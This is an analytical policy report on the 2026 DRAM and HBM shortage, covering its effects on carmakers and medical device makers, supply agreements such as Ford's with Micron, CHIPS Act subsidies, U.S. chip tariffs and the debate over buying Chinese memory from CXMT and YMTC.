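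Carmakers choose a model's chips years before it goes on sale, build the model for several more years and supply spare parts for a decade or longer. New cars therefore often use DDR4 or its low-power relative, LPDDR4, after PC and phone makers have switched to newer memory. Factory controllers, hospital scanners and mobile phone masts also stay in service for many years. Old memory used to be the cheap and safe choice for such products, but it is now one of the scarcest kinds.

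Switching to newer memory is slow. DDR5 doesn't work with a processor and circuit board designed for DDR4, so the manufacturer has to redesign part of the product. A carmaker must then test the new design in extreme heat and cold and under constant vibration. A maker of medical equipment may also need a regulator to review the change. Telecommunications companies run their own trials before they install new equipment. The shortage may be over before all this is finished.

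A memory maker with too few chips has reason to supply its larger customers first, which makes the shortage worse for companies that place small orders. A manufacturer that sells 2,000 hospital scanners a year, each with 128 gigabytes of memory, needs 256,000 gigabytes. One data center with 100,000 AI processors, each with 288 gigabytes of HBM, needs 28.8 million gigabytes, over a hundred times as much, not counting its ordinary memory.

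In June 2026, an industry coalition asked the Trump administration to act urgently, warning that data centers' demand for memory could raise prices in the car, medical and telecommunications industries (Uko, 2026, *Industry coalition urges Trump administration to take urgent action*). The companies in the coalition would benefit from government help. A TechInsights executive quoted by Burke and colleagues went further, saying that an MRI machine might become more expensive or "may not get made". Both warnings are predictions, and the executive gave no example of a cancelled machine.

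The documented harm is that phone makers shipped 22% fewer phones in the third quarter, Microsoft raised its console prices, and companies that had already signed contracts for servers had to pay more for them. Micron's nine automotive agreements show that car industry buyers took the risk seriously, but they don't show that any factory had stopped.

### How Ford secured its supply

Ford signed a strategic customer agreement with Micron in 2026 for memory and storage for its next generation of vehicles. According to the press release, reposted in the thread *DRAM Pricing Jumps 50%, Only 70% of Orders Getting Filled*, Micron is raising its output of automotive memory and adding capacity for long-lived products, partly by expanding DRAM production at its fab in Manassas, Virginia.

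Such an agreement is cheap insurance for a carmaker. Suppose it commits to buying $200 of memory for each of 100,000 cars, or $20 million. If sales then fall by 10%, it has paid $2 million for memory it doesn't need. If it has no agreement and a shortage stops it from building just 1,000 cars that would have earned $5,000 each, it loses $5 million. On average, the carmaker does better with the agreement even if a drop in sales is twice as likely as a shortage.

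Micron also benefits, because a carmaker's orders don't depend on AI budgets and should hold up better than a neocloud's if AI spending collapses. Car sales slump too, but not necessarily at the same time. Ford can also plan its production years ahead, and it is large enough to make a multi-year contract worthwhile for Micron.

### What smaller buyers can do

Most companies that use memory are much smaller than Ford. IDC estimates that AI customers have already secured about half of the available memory output through supply agreements and orders, leaving everyone else to share the rest. Geerling's *The RAM Shortage Comes for Us All* says that price rises are worse the smaller the company is.

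IDC found in June that buyers were reconsidering long-term agreements, second suppliers and designs that use less memory. All three are harder for a small firm. A memory maker may not offer a small firm a long contract, and even if it does, the firm may be unable to afford a deposit or risk having to pay for chips it can't use.

Adding CXMT as a second supplier may not help, because its output is booked through the end of 2027, according to a DigiTimes report. Dell, HP and Apple got some of that output, while smaller PC brands got almost nothing. Nanya and Winbond are more promising for companies that need older types of DRAM, but a carmaker or medical company would still have to test and approve their chips.

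Companies can more easily redesign a product to use less memory when the new design doesn't need lengthy approval. Raspberry Pi, which makes small, cheap computers for hobbyists and industry, added a version of its Raspberry Pi 5 with only 1 gigabyte of memory and raised the prices of its other models. A company that makes heart monitors can't change its designs nearly as quickly because they need that approval.

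Small firms could also buy together, for example through a distributor that signs one large agreement and divides the chips among them. Suppose ten firms of equal size each typically misforecast their demand by 50%. If their errors are unrelated, the forecast of their combined demand is typically off by about 16% (50% ÷ √10), so the group can promise to buy a fixed amount with much less risk than any member could alone. A recession would weaken this protection, because all ten would sell less at once.

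The easiest option is to buy extra chips and store them. For a company that needs a few thousand DDR4 chips a year for a product with eight years left, this may well be the best choice, even at record prices. But stockpiling leaves fewer chips for other buyers during the shortage, and once these companies think they have enough, they will stop ordering for a while, much as buyers did before the 2023 bust.

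## What does it mean for U.S. supply chains, and what should the government do?

The United States makes less than 2% of the world's advanced memory. New plants should raise that share over the next decade, but most will open too late to ease the 2026 shortage. They also won't guarantee memory for carmakers or hospitals, because their owners can still sell to the highest bidder. The government can do little to end the shortage quickly. Its better options are to find out how much of the demand is real, speed up approvals, and keep supporting American plants through the next slump.

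### Where the chips come from

Samsung makes its DRAM in South Korea. SK hynix makes most of its DRAM there and the rest in Wuxi, China. Micron is American, but it makes most of its DRAM in Taiwan and Japan. Its one high-volume U.S. DRAM fab, in Manassas, Virginia, mainly makes older types for cars, factories and the military.

HBM travels further during production. For HBM4, TSMC makes SK hynix's base dies in Taiwan and sends them to South Korea, where SK hynix stacks its DRAM on top. The finished stacks usually go back to Taiwan, where TSMC mounts them beside AI processors. American data centers therefore depend on factories in both Taiwan and South Korea for this memory.

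In its July paper on the shortage, CSIS says that Micron makes less than 2% of its own memory in the United States and that federal support should raise this to 10% in the next decade. But in 2024 the Commerce Department used the same two figures for the country's share of the world's advanced memory production. The department's version fits Micron's plans better. Micron has between a fifth and a quarter of the world market and wants to make 40% of its DRAM in the United States, which would give the country 8–10% of world output.

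### Two different weaknesses

The first weakness is that U.S. supply chains depend on a few places abroad. An earthquake in Taiwan in April 2024 reduced Micron's DRAM supply for one quarter by up to a mid-single-digit percentage. For a company of Micron's size, a 5% loss is about 1% of the world's supply, which is close to TrendForce's estimate of the entire DRAM shortage in 2026. A blockade of Taiwan would do far more damage because it would cut off both Micron's largest DRAM plants and TSMC's packaging lines.

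The other weakness is that AI companies can outbid everyone else, wherever the chips are made. *Financial Markets Are Sounding the Alarm on Memory Chips* (Tews, 2026), an article for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, points out that carmakers, appliance makers, medical device firms and defense contractors have less money than AI companies. If a data center offers $120 for a memory module and a carmaker offers $100, a fab in Idaho will sell to the data center, just as a fab in South Korea would. The Idaho fab helps the carmaker only by adding to world supply and lowering prices for everyone, and a new fab in Japan would do that equally well.

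New American fabs therefore reduce dependence on foreign production but don't stop AI data centers from outbidding other buyers. Long-term agreements help protect a carmaker from being outbid by giving it a claim on some of Micron's chips, but those chips may still come from Taiwan. The Manassas fab helps with both problems because it is in the United States and makes long-lived memory that AI data centers rarely want, but it is a small part of the government's program.

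### What the new American plants would change

Most federal support comes from the CHIPS Act of 2022, which set aside $39 billion for manufacturing incentives.

| Project | What it will do | Expected output | Federal support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micron Idaho 1 and 2 | Make DRAM | First wafers in mid-2027 and at the end of 2028 | More than $6 billion, shared with New York |
| Micron New York 1 | Make DRAM | About 2030 | Included above |
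| Micron Manassas, Virginia | Make long-lived DRAM | Already operating, now expanding | Up to $275 million |
| SK hynix Indiana | Stack and package HBM | Second half of 2029 | $458 million in grants, up to $500 million in loans |

Micron's new fabs would reduce dependence the most, since a DRAM fab is harder to replace in an emergency than a packaging line. But the first one is unlikely to add much memory before 2028, when TrendForce expects prices to already be falling. Even starting construction can take years. Micron announced its New York project in October 2022 and broke ground in January 2026.

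SK hynix's plant in West Lafayette, Indiana, will cost $4 billion and include a packaging line and a research facility (Lee, 2026, *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire*). The plant won't make DRAM, so SK hynix will have to bring in the dies. If shipments from South Korea stopped, the plant could keep working only until its stock ran out. Its main benefit for resilience is that SK hynix would have a second place to stack HBM if its lines in South Korea were damaged.

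Even that depends on other projects, because someone still has to mount the finished stacks beside AI processors, and most of that work happens in Taiwan. TSMC and the packaging company Amkor plan to do it in Arizona. If their plants are late, SK hynix will fly dies from South Korea to Indiana and finished stacks from Indiana to Taiwan, a longer supply chain than the one it replaces.

SK hynix had also been considering a much larger investment through its subsidiary Solidigm, which makes solid-state drives. Solidigm planned to spend about $45 billion on two NAND plants in Marcy, New York, and hoped to pay for them partly with revenue from an expanded factory in Dalian, China. But that expansion needed American-made equipment, and the U.S. government had not granted the export licences. Lee reports that Solidigm has now scrapped the New York plan. SK hynix, however, said Solidigm was still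 reviewing ways to expand and had settled on nothing, according to 蕃新聞's *川普再祭300％關稅威脅！不赴美設廠就課重稅 韓國半導體業首當其衝* (2026), a report from Taiwan.

Either way, two American policies conflict. The government wants Korean companies to build in the United States and also wants to limit what they build in China, but the Chinese factory was supposed to help pay for the American ones. There may be good security reasons to refuse the licences, but refusing them may mean losing a project eleven times the size of the Indiana plant.

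### Is the top of a boom the right time for subsidies?

Shivakumar and colleagues are concerned about resilience, investment and overcapacity, which are hard to address at the same time. More American fabs make supply more resilient. But governments tend to fund them during a shortage, when makers are already expanding, so the subsidized fabs may open in a glut. If the government waits for prices to fall before funding fabs, it does nothing about the shortage.

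Delaying new subsidies would do less harm than it seems, because they would do almost nothing to relieve this shortage. A fab started on a new site in early 2027 would open in late 2031 if it were built at the pace of Micron's first Idaho fab. Even SK hynix, whose forecast is among the longest, expects the shortage to last only through 2030.

The makers don't lack money either. Micron's award of more than $6 billion would cover about six weeks of the $50 billion or more it plans to invest in fiscal 2027. But the award can change where Micron builds, because fabs cost more to build and run in the United States than in Asia. If a subsidy moves a planned fab from Japan to Idaho, global capacity stays the same, so the move doesn't add to a glut.

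If every subsidized fab instead adds to world capacity, raising the American share of world output from 2% to 10% over ten years would add roughly 0.8% to supply each year. With half the market under contract and a demand elasticity of 0.5, the formula for the open-market price implies that each year's addition would lower that price by about 3%. The added supply is small compared with the 50% rise in DRAM capacity that Hwang projects between 2026 and 2028, so American subsidies alone are unlikely to cause a bust. The risk is greater if many governments subsidize fabs at once, and Japan and China already do.

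The federal investment tax credit, known as 48D, pushes companies to build at the peak. It covers 35% of the cost of a chip plant, or $7 billion on a $20 billion plant. As of July 2026, it applied only to projects that began construction by the end of the year, so a company that waited until January to see how demand developed would lose the entire credit.

SEMI, the trade association for the chip manufacturing supply chain, asked the government to extend the credit as a way to produce memory sooner, in a letter titled *Demand-Driven Memory Chip Shortage and Recommended Federal Actions* (SEMI, 2026). An extension might instead delay production by letting companies start building later, but that could be an advantage if it keeps them from all building at once.

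Government support would probably do the most good in a slump, when memory makers cancel projects they later need. A loan that became available when memory prices fell close to cost might have kept Micron's delayed Idaho fab on schedule through the 2023 bust. Such a loan would be politically difficult, because the government would be financing new capacity in a market that already had too much.

Charles Wessner, who co-wrote the CSIS report, called for "more than one-time investments or isolated policy actions" in his April testimony to a House subcommittee, *Computing Power and Competition* (Wessner, 2026). He was discussing chips in general, and he supported keeping or enlarging the tax credit, speeding up permits and doing more packaging in the United States. The case for steadier support seems especially strong for memory, where losses from one bust can offset a large award. Micron's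 net loss in fiscal 2023 alone was almost as large as its main CHIPS award.

### What industry groups and analysts want

Nine industry associations whose members buy memory wrote to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to CSIS, they asked for more production in the United States and allied countries, trade deals that strengthen supply chains, a fair share of existing output for consumer-facing companies, a new look at CHIPS Act funding, and fewer regulatory barriers to supply. Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio, who is worried about the car industry, urged the administration to put American demand first in its dealings with the three large memory makers.

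In IndustryWeek's *Memory Chips Are in Short Supply* (2026), Jeff Ferry of the Coalition for a Prosperous America, a group of American producers that supports tariffs, warns that the shortage could slow progress and raise costs for American consumers. He argues for investing in production at home and with trusted allies rather than relying on Chinese chipmakers.

| Proposal | Supporters | Reasoning | Main objection | When it could help |
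|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve chips for non-AI industries | The nine associations and, in part, Moreno | AI companies outbid everyone else | Other buyers go without | Within months |
| Hold a formal inquiry | Tews | Officials need to know who is short and why | It produces no chips | Within months |
| Extend the tax credit and speed up permits | SEMI, Wessner | American plants are slow and expensive to build | New capacity may arrive in a glut | About 2030 |
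| Give tax relief to buyers | SEMI | It offsets higher prices | It raises demand without adding supply | Little, while supply is fixed |
| Expand domestic production | Ferry | It reduces reliance on foreign makers | It doesn't prevent outbidding | 2028 or later |
| Impose tariffs | The Trump administration | Companies will build in the United States to avoid them | Prices rise during the shortage | About five years after a new fab is started |
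| Buy Chinese memory | Apple and some analysts | Ordinary devices need another source | Security, dependence and limited supply | Limited before 2028 |

Reserving chips is the only proposal that deals directly with the outbidding, but it can't remove the shortage. If buyers want 102 units and makers produce 100, guaranteeing 20 to carmakers and hospitals leaves other buyers two units short.

That may still be a good trade. One missing chip can hold up a whole car, while a small memory shortage only means that a cloud company builds slightly fewer servers. The quantities are also manageable. If Americans buy 16 million new cars and light trucks a year and each needs 16 gigabytes of memory, the total is 256 million gigabytes, about as much as the HBM in nine data centers with 100,000 AI processors each. Reserving enough memory for all phones and PCs would be a much larger intervention.

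The three makers and SEMI oppose measures that would distort prices or production decisions. They benefit from the present arrangement, since the makers are earning record profits and many of SEMI's 3,000 members supply them. But price controls would cause problems. If the government capped the price of ordinary DRAM but not HBM, makers would have a reason to move more wafers to HBM, and ordinary memory would become even scarcer. A small reservation at market prices would avoid this, though officials would still have to decide who qualified.

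SEMI's own proposal of tax relief for people who buy certain electronics has a similar flaw. If the number of memory chips is fixed, a $50 credit on a laptop lets buyers pay up to $50 more for the same supply, and much of the money would end up with memory makers.

A better idea in the same letter is for the Food and Drug Administration to speed up its reviews of medical devices redesigned for newer memory, so that manufacturers could stop competing for scarce DDR4 sooner. This would have little downside as long as the reviews remained thorough.

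An inquiry would also cost little. Tews wants one to cover the car, defence, medical and consumer electronics industries, and to check whether the shift to AI memory is compatible with the aims of the CHIPS Act. In 2021 the Commerce Department asked chipmakers and their customers about orders and inventories, and learned that the typical buyer's stock of important chips had fallen from 40 days to less than five. A similar survey of memory buyers could show how many have ordered the same chips from several makers, which forecasters suspect is happening but can't measure. That would help officials judge how much new capacity is worth supporting. But companies guard this information closely, and in 2021 Samsung and SK hynix withheld sensitive details about their customers.

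### What the government has done so far

The Trump administration has mostly used pressure and tariffs. In July Lutnick called on Samsung to expand memory production in the United States (Farooqui, 2026, *US government wants Samsung to make more memory chips in the country*). By September the U.S. and South Korean governments were discussing chip investments as part of wider negotiations (Wang, 2026, *US chip tariffs raise stakes for Samsung, SK Hynix's US memory plans*).

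The chip tariff that took effect in January 2026 barely applies to memory. It is a 25% duty on certain advanced logic chips, mainly AI processors, and the products that contain them. *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026) lists seven exemptions, including one for American data centers. Hsiao (2026) reports in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* that the data center exemption largely spared $143.2 billion of computer imports from the duty in the first half of the year.

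The exemption may not last. The Commerce Department was supposed to report on it by 1 July but had published nothing by late August. That month the administration was considering wider tariffs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration weighs expanding chip tariffs to laptops, consoles, and servers*. The Computer and Communications Industry Association estimates that applying the 25% rate to data centers would cost the economy $90 billion a year and eliminate 243,000 jobs. The association's members include Amazon, Google and Meta, which would pay much of the tariff.

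The administration has given two accounts of what a company must do to avoid the next tariff. In early September Lutnick said the tariff would be broad but would exempt companies that commit to manufacturing in the United States, according to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*. On 4 December Trump threatened foreign companies with tariffs of 100%, 200% or 300%, depending on the industry, and said they would end once a company's American factory began production, 蕃新聞 reports. Under Trump's version, a memory maker would pay tariffs for about five more years, the time between committing to a fab and producing chips in it.

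A third version ties the exemption to the size of the American plant. The United States agreed to such terms with Taiwan in January, and Korean companies may face similar ones, according to the Korean report *미국에 더 지어야 관세 면제* (이, 2026). Under the Taiwanese terms, a company building an American fab can import 2.5 times the fab's planned output without paying the chip duty. Once the fab opens, the allowance falls to 1.5 times its output.

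Suppose a Korean company sells Americans 200,000 wafers' worth of memory a month. It could import all of it duty-free only while building a U.S. fab with a capacity of at least 80,000 wafers a month. Once the fab opened, the company could make 80,000 wafers there and import the other 120,000 duty-free. The fab would have about an eighth of SK hynix's total capacity in early 2026. If Samsung and SK hynix both built such fabs in addition to their Korean plans, the tariff could do more to cause a glut than the CHIPS Act.

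The tariff's first effect, though, would be to raise American prices. As long as buyers elsewhere will take every module at $100, a maker has no reason to accept less from an American, who would pay up to $125 with a 25% tariff. Makers would absorb more of the tariff in a glut, when they need the sales. The administration is threatening to impose it during a shortage, when it would cost American buyers the most.

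In a separate trade case, the U.S. Trade Representative published a finding in early December that South Korea has "structural excess capacity" in manufacturing and proposed considering extra duties of up to 25%. According to Lee, the finding described the country's memory industry as too concentrated, with two companies making more than 70% of the world's DRAM. Including memory in a complaint about excess capacity is strange when American buyers can't find enough of it. But the proposed duties would not apply to chips, because chips come under a different tariff law, as 안 (2026) reports in *반도체·車, '과잉생산' 지목됐지만 이번 관세선 빠져*.

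A patent dispute could also disrupt imports. The U.S. International Trade Commission is investigating a complaint by Netlist, a small California company that owns memory patents, and could block imports of DDR5 server memory and HBM as a result, according to Hsiao (2026), in *As Trump pushes chips onshore, Netlist's ITC memory bid could keep Samsung*. A complete ban seems unlikely, since the president can overrule the agency and the companies can settle. But the United States makes so little memory that domestic producers would struggle to replace the imports lost to even a partial ban.

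### Should American companies buy Chinese memory?

American companies can already buy standard memory from CXMT and YMTC. The main U.S. restrictions limit what companies can send to the two Chinese makers, not what they can buy from them:

- The Pentagon lists both as Chinese military companies. The list doesn't ban private purchases, though the Pentagon itself can't sign contracts with listed companies.
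- YMTC is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, so American companies need a licence to supply it with goods or technology. CXMT is not on that list.
- A separate export rule restricts supplies for advanced chipmaking in China, and CSIS notes that it applies to CXMT.
- From December 2027, federal agencies may not buy electronics that contain either company's chips.

The Pentagon's list has changed more than a security judgement should. The Pentagon dropped both companies in February 2026 without explanation, then reinstated them. CXMT, which joined the list in January 2025, stayed on it after a review in June and has sued to be removed, according to Evertiq's *CXMT sues Pentagon over ‘Chinese military company’ designation* (2026). Tom's Hardware reports in *China's top DRAM maker CXMT sues Pentagon over its blacklisting* that the company argues its chips are standard civilian products.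 That is true of the chips, but a company that makes civilian products could still have military ties.

Apple has pushed hardest for access to Chinese memory chips. In June it was seeking the government's approval to buy from CXMT, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Apple wants US approval to buy chips from CXMT* (Constantin, 2026). It wanted an assurance that the Commerce Department would not add CXMT to the Entity List. In August Lutnick said he had told Apple that the administration opposed the purchases. But *Why the US cannot stop Apple buying Chinese memory chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that he had no rule to enforce this. A company needs a licence to share the product information that goes into a custom chip, but Apple's chief operating officer, Sabih Khan, said of memory that "there isn't a lot of customization".

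In a letter led by Senators Jim Banks and Chuck Schumer, members of Congress from both parties asked Apple not to use Chinese memory chips, even in devices sold only in China, according to Prokerala's *US lawmakers ask Apple to drop plans to source chips*. In November, Senator Tom Cotton called for banning the Chinese memory maker CXMT from the U.S. market, as Seyfferth (2026) reports in *Senator Cotton fordert US-Verbot für Chinas Speicherhersteller CXMT*.

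The argument for buying Chinese memory is that phones and games consoles are not sensitive systems, and a standard DRAM chip from CXMT does the same job as one from Samsung. Using CXMT's chips in these products would leave more of the other makers' output for cars, hospitals and the military. Apple could limit the risk further by using the chips only in phones it sells in China.

The benefit is smaller than this suggests, because CXMT has no spare output before 2028. If Apple gets a million more chips from CXMT, some other buyer gets a million fewer and has to look for them at Samsung or SK hynix. Apple would be better off, and might pay less, but total memory supply would not change. More American orders would increase supply only if they led CXMT to build more fabs, which is what opponents of the purchases fear most.

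In *Between a Rock and a Hard Place*, a November CSIS analysis, Williams (2026) says American companies face a choice between short-term needs and longer-term considerations. There are several kinds of longer-term risk, and they don't all apply equally.

Tampering is a smaller risk with plain DRAM than with solid-state drives. A DRAM chip has no internet connection and depends on the processor for instructions, so stealing data through it would be difficult. A solid-state drive contains a small computer that runs software and handles every file the user saves. A sensible rule could therefore be stricter about YMTC's finished drives than about CXMT's DRAM chips.

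Dependence on Chinese memory matters more. If a company buys 30% of its memory from CXMT and the Chinese government stops the exports, the company has to replace that 30% in a market where even a small shortage raises prices sharply. Limiting Chinese memory to a small share of a company's purchases would reduce the damage. It would also reduce the American money going to CXMT, which is trying to develop HBM that Chinese AI companies could use.

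The risk to American production is greatest after the shortage ends. In his testimony, Wessner said that China's aim in chips is "not immediate profitability but market dominance and strategic leverage". A maker backed by a government with that aim can keep selling below cost in a glut, when Micron would be trying to fill its new fabs in Idaho. American buyers would welcome the low prices, and the U.S. government might then have to choose between blocking cheap Chinese memory and paying Micron to keep open fabs that the government has already subsidized.
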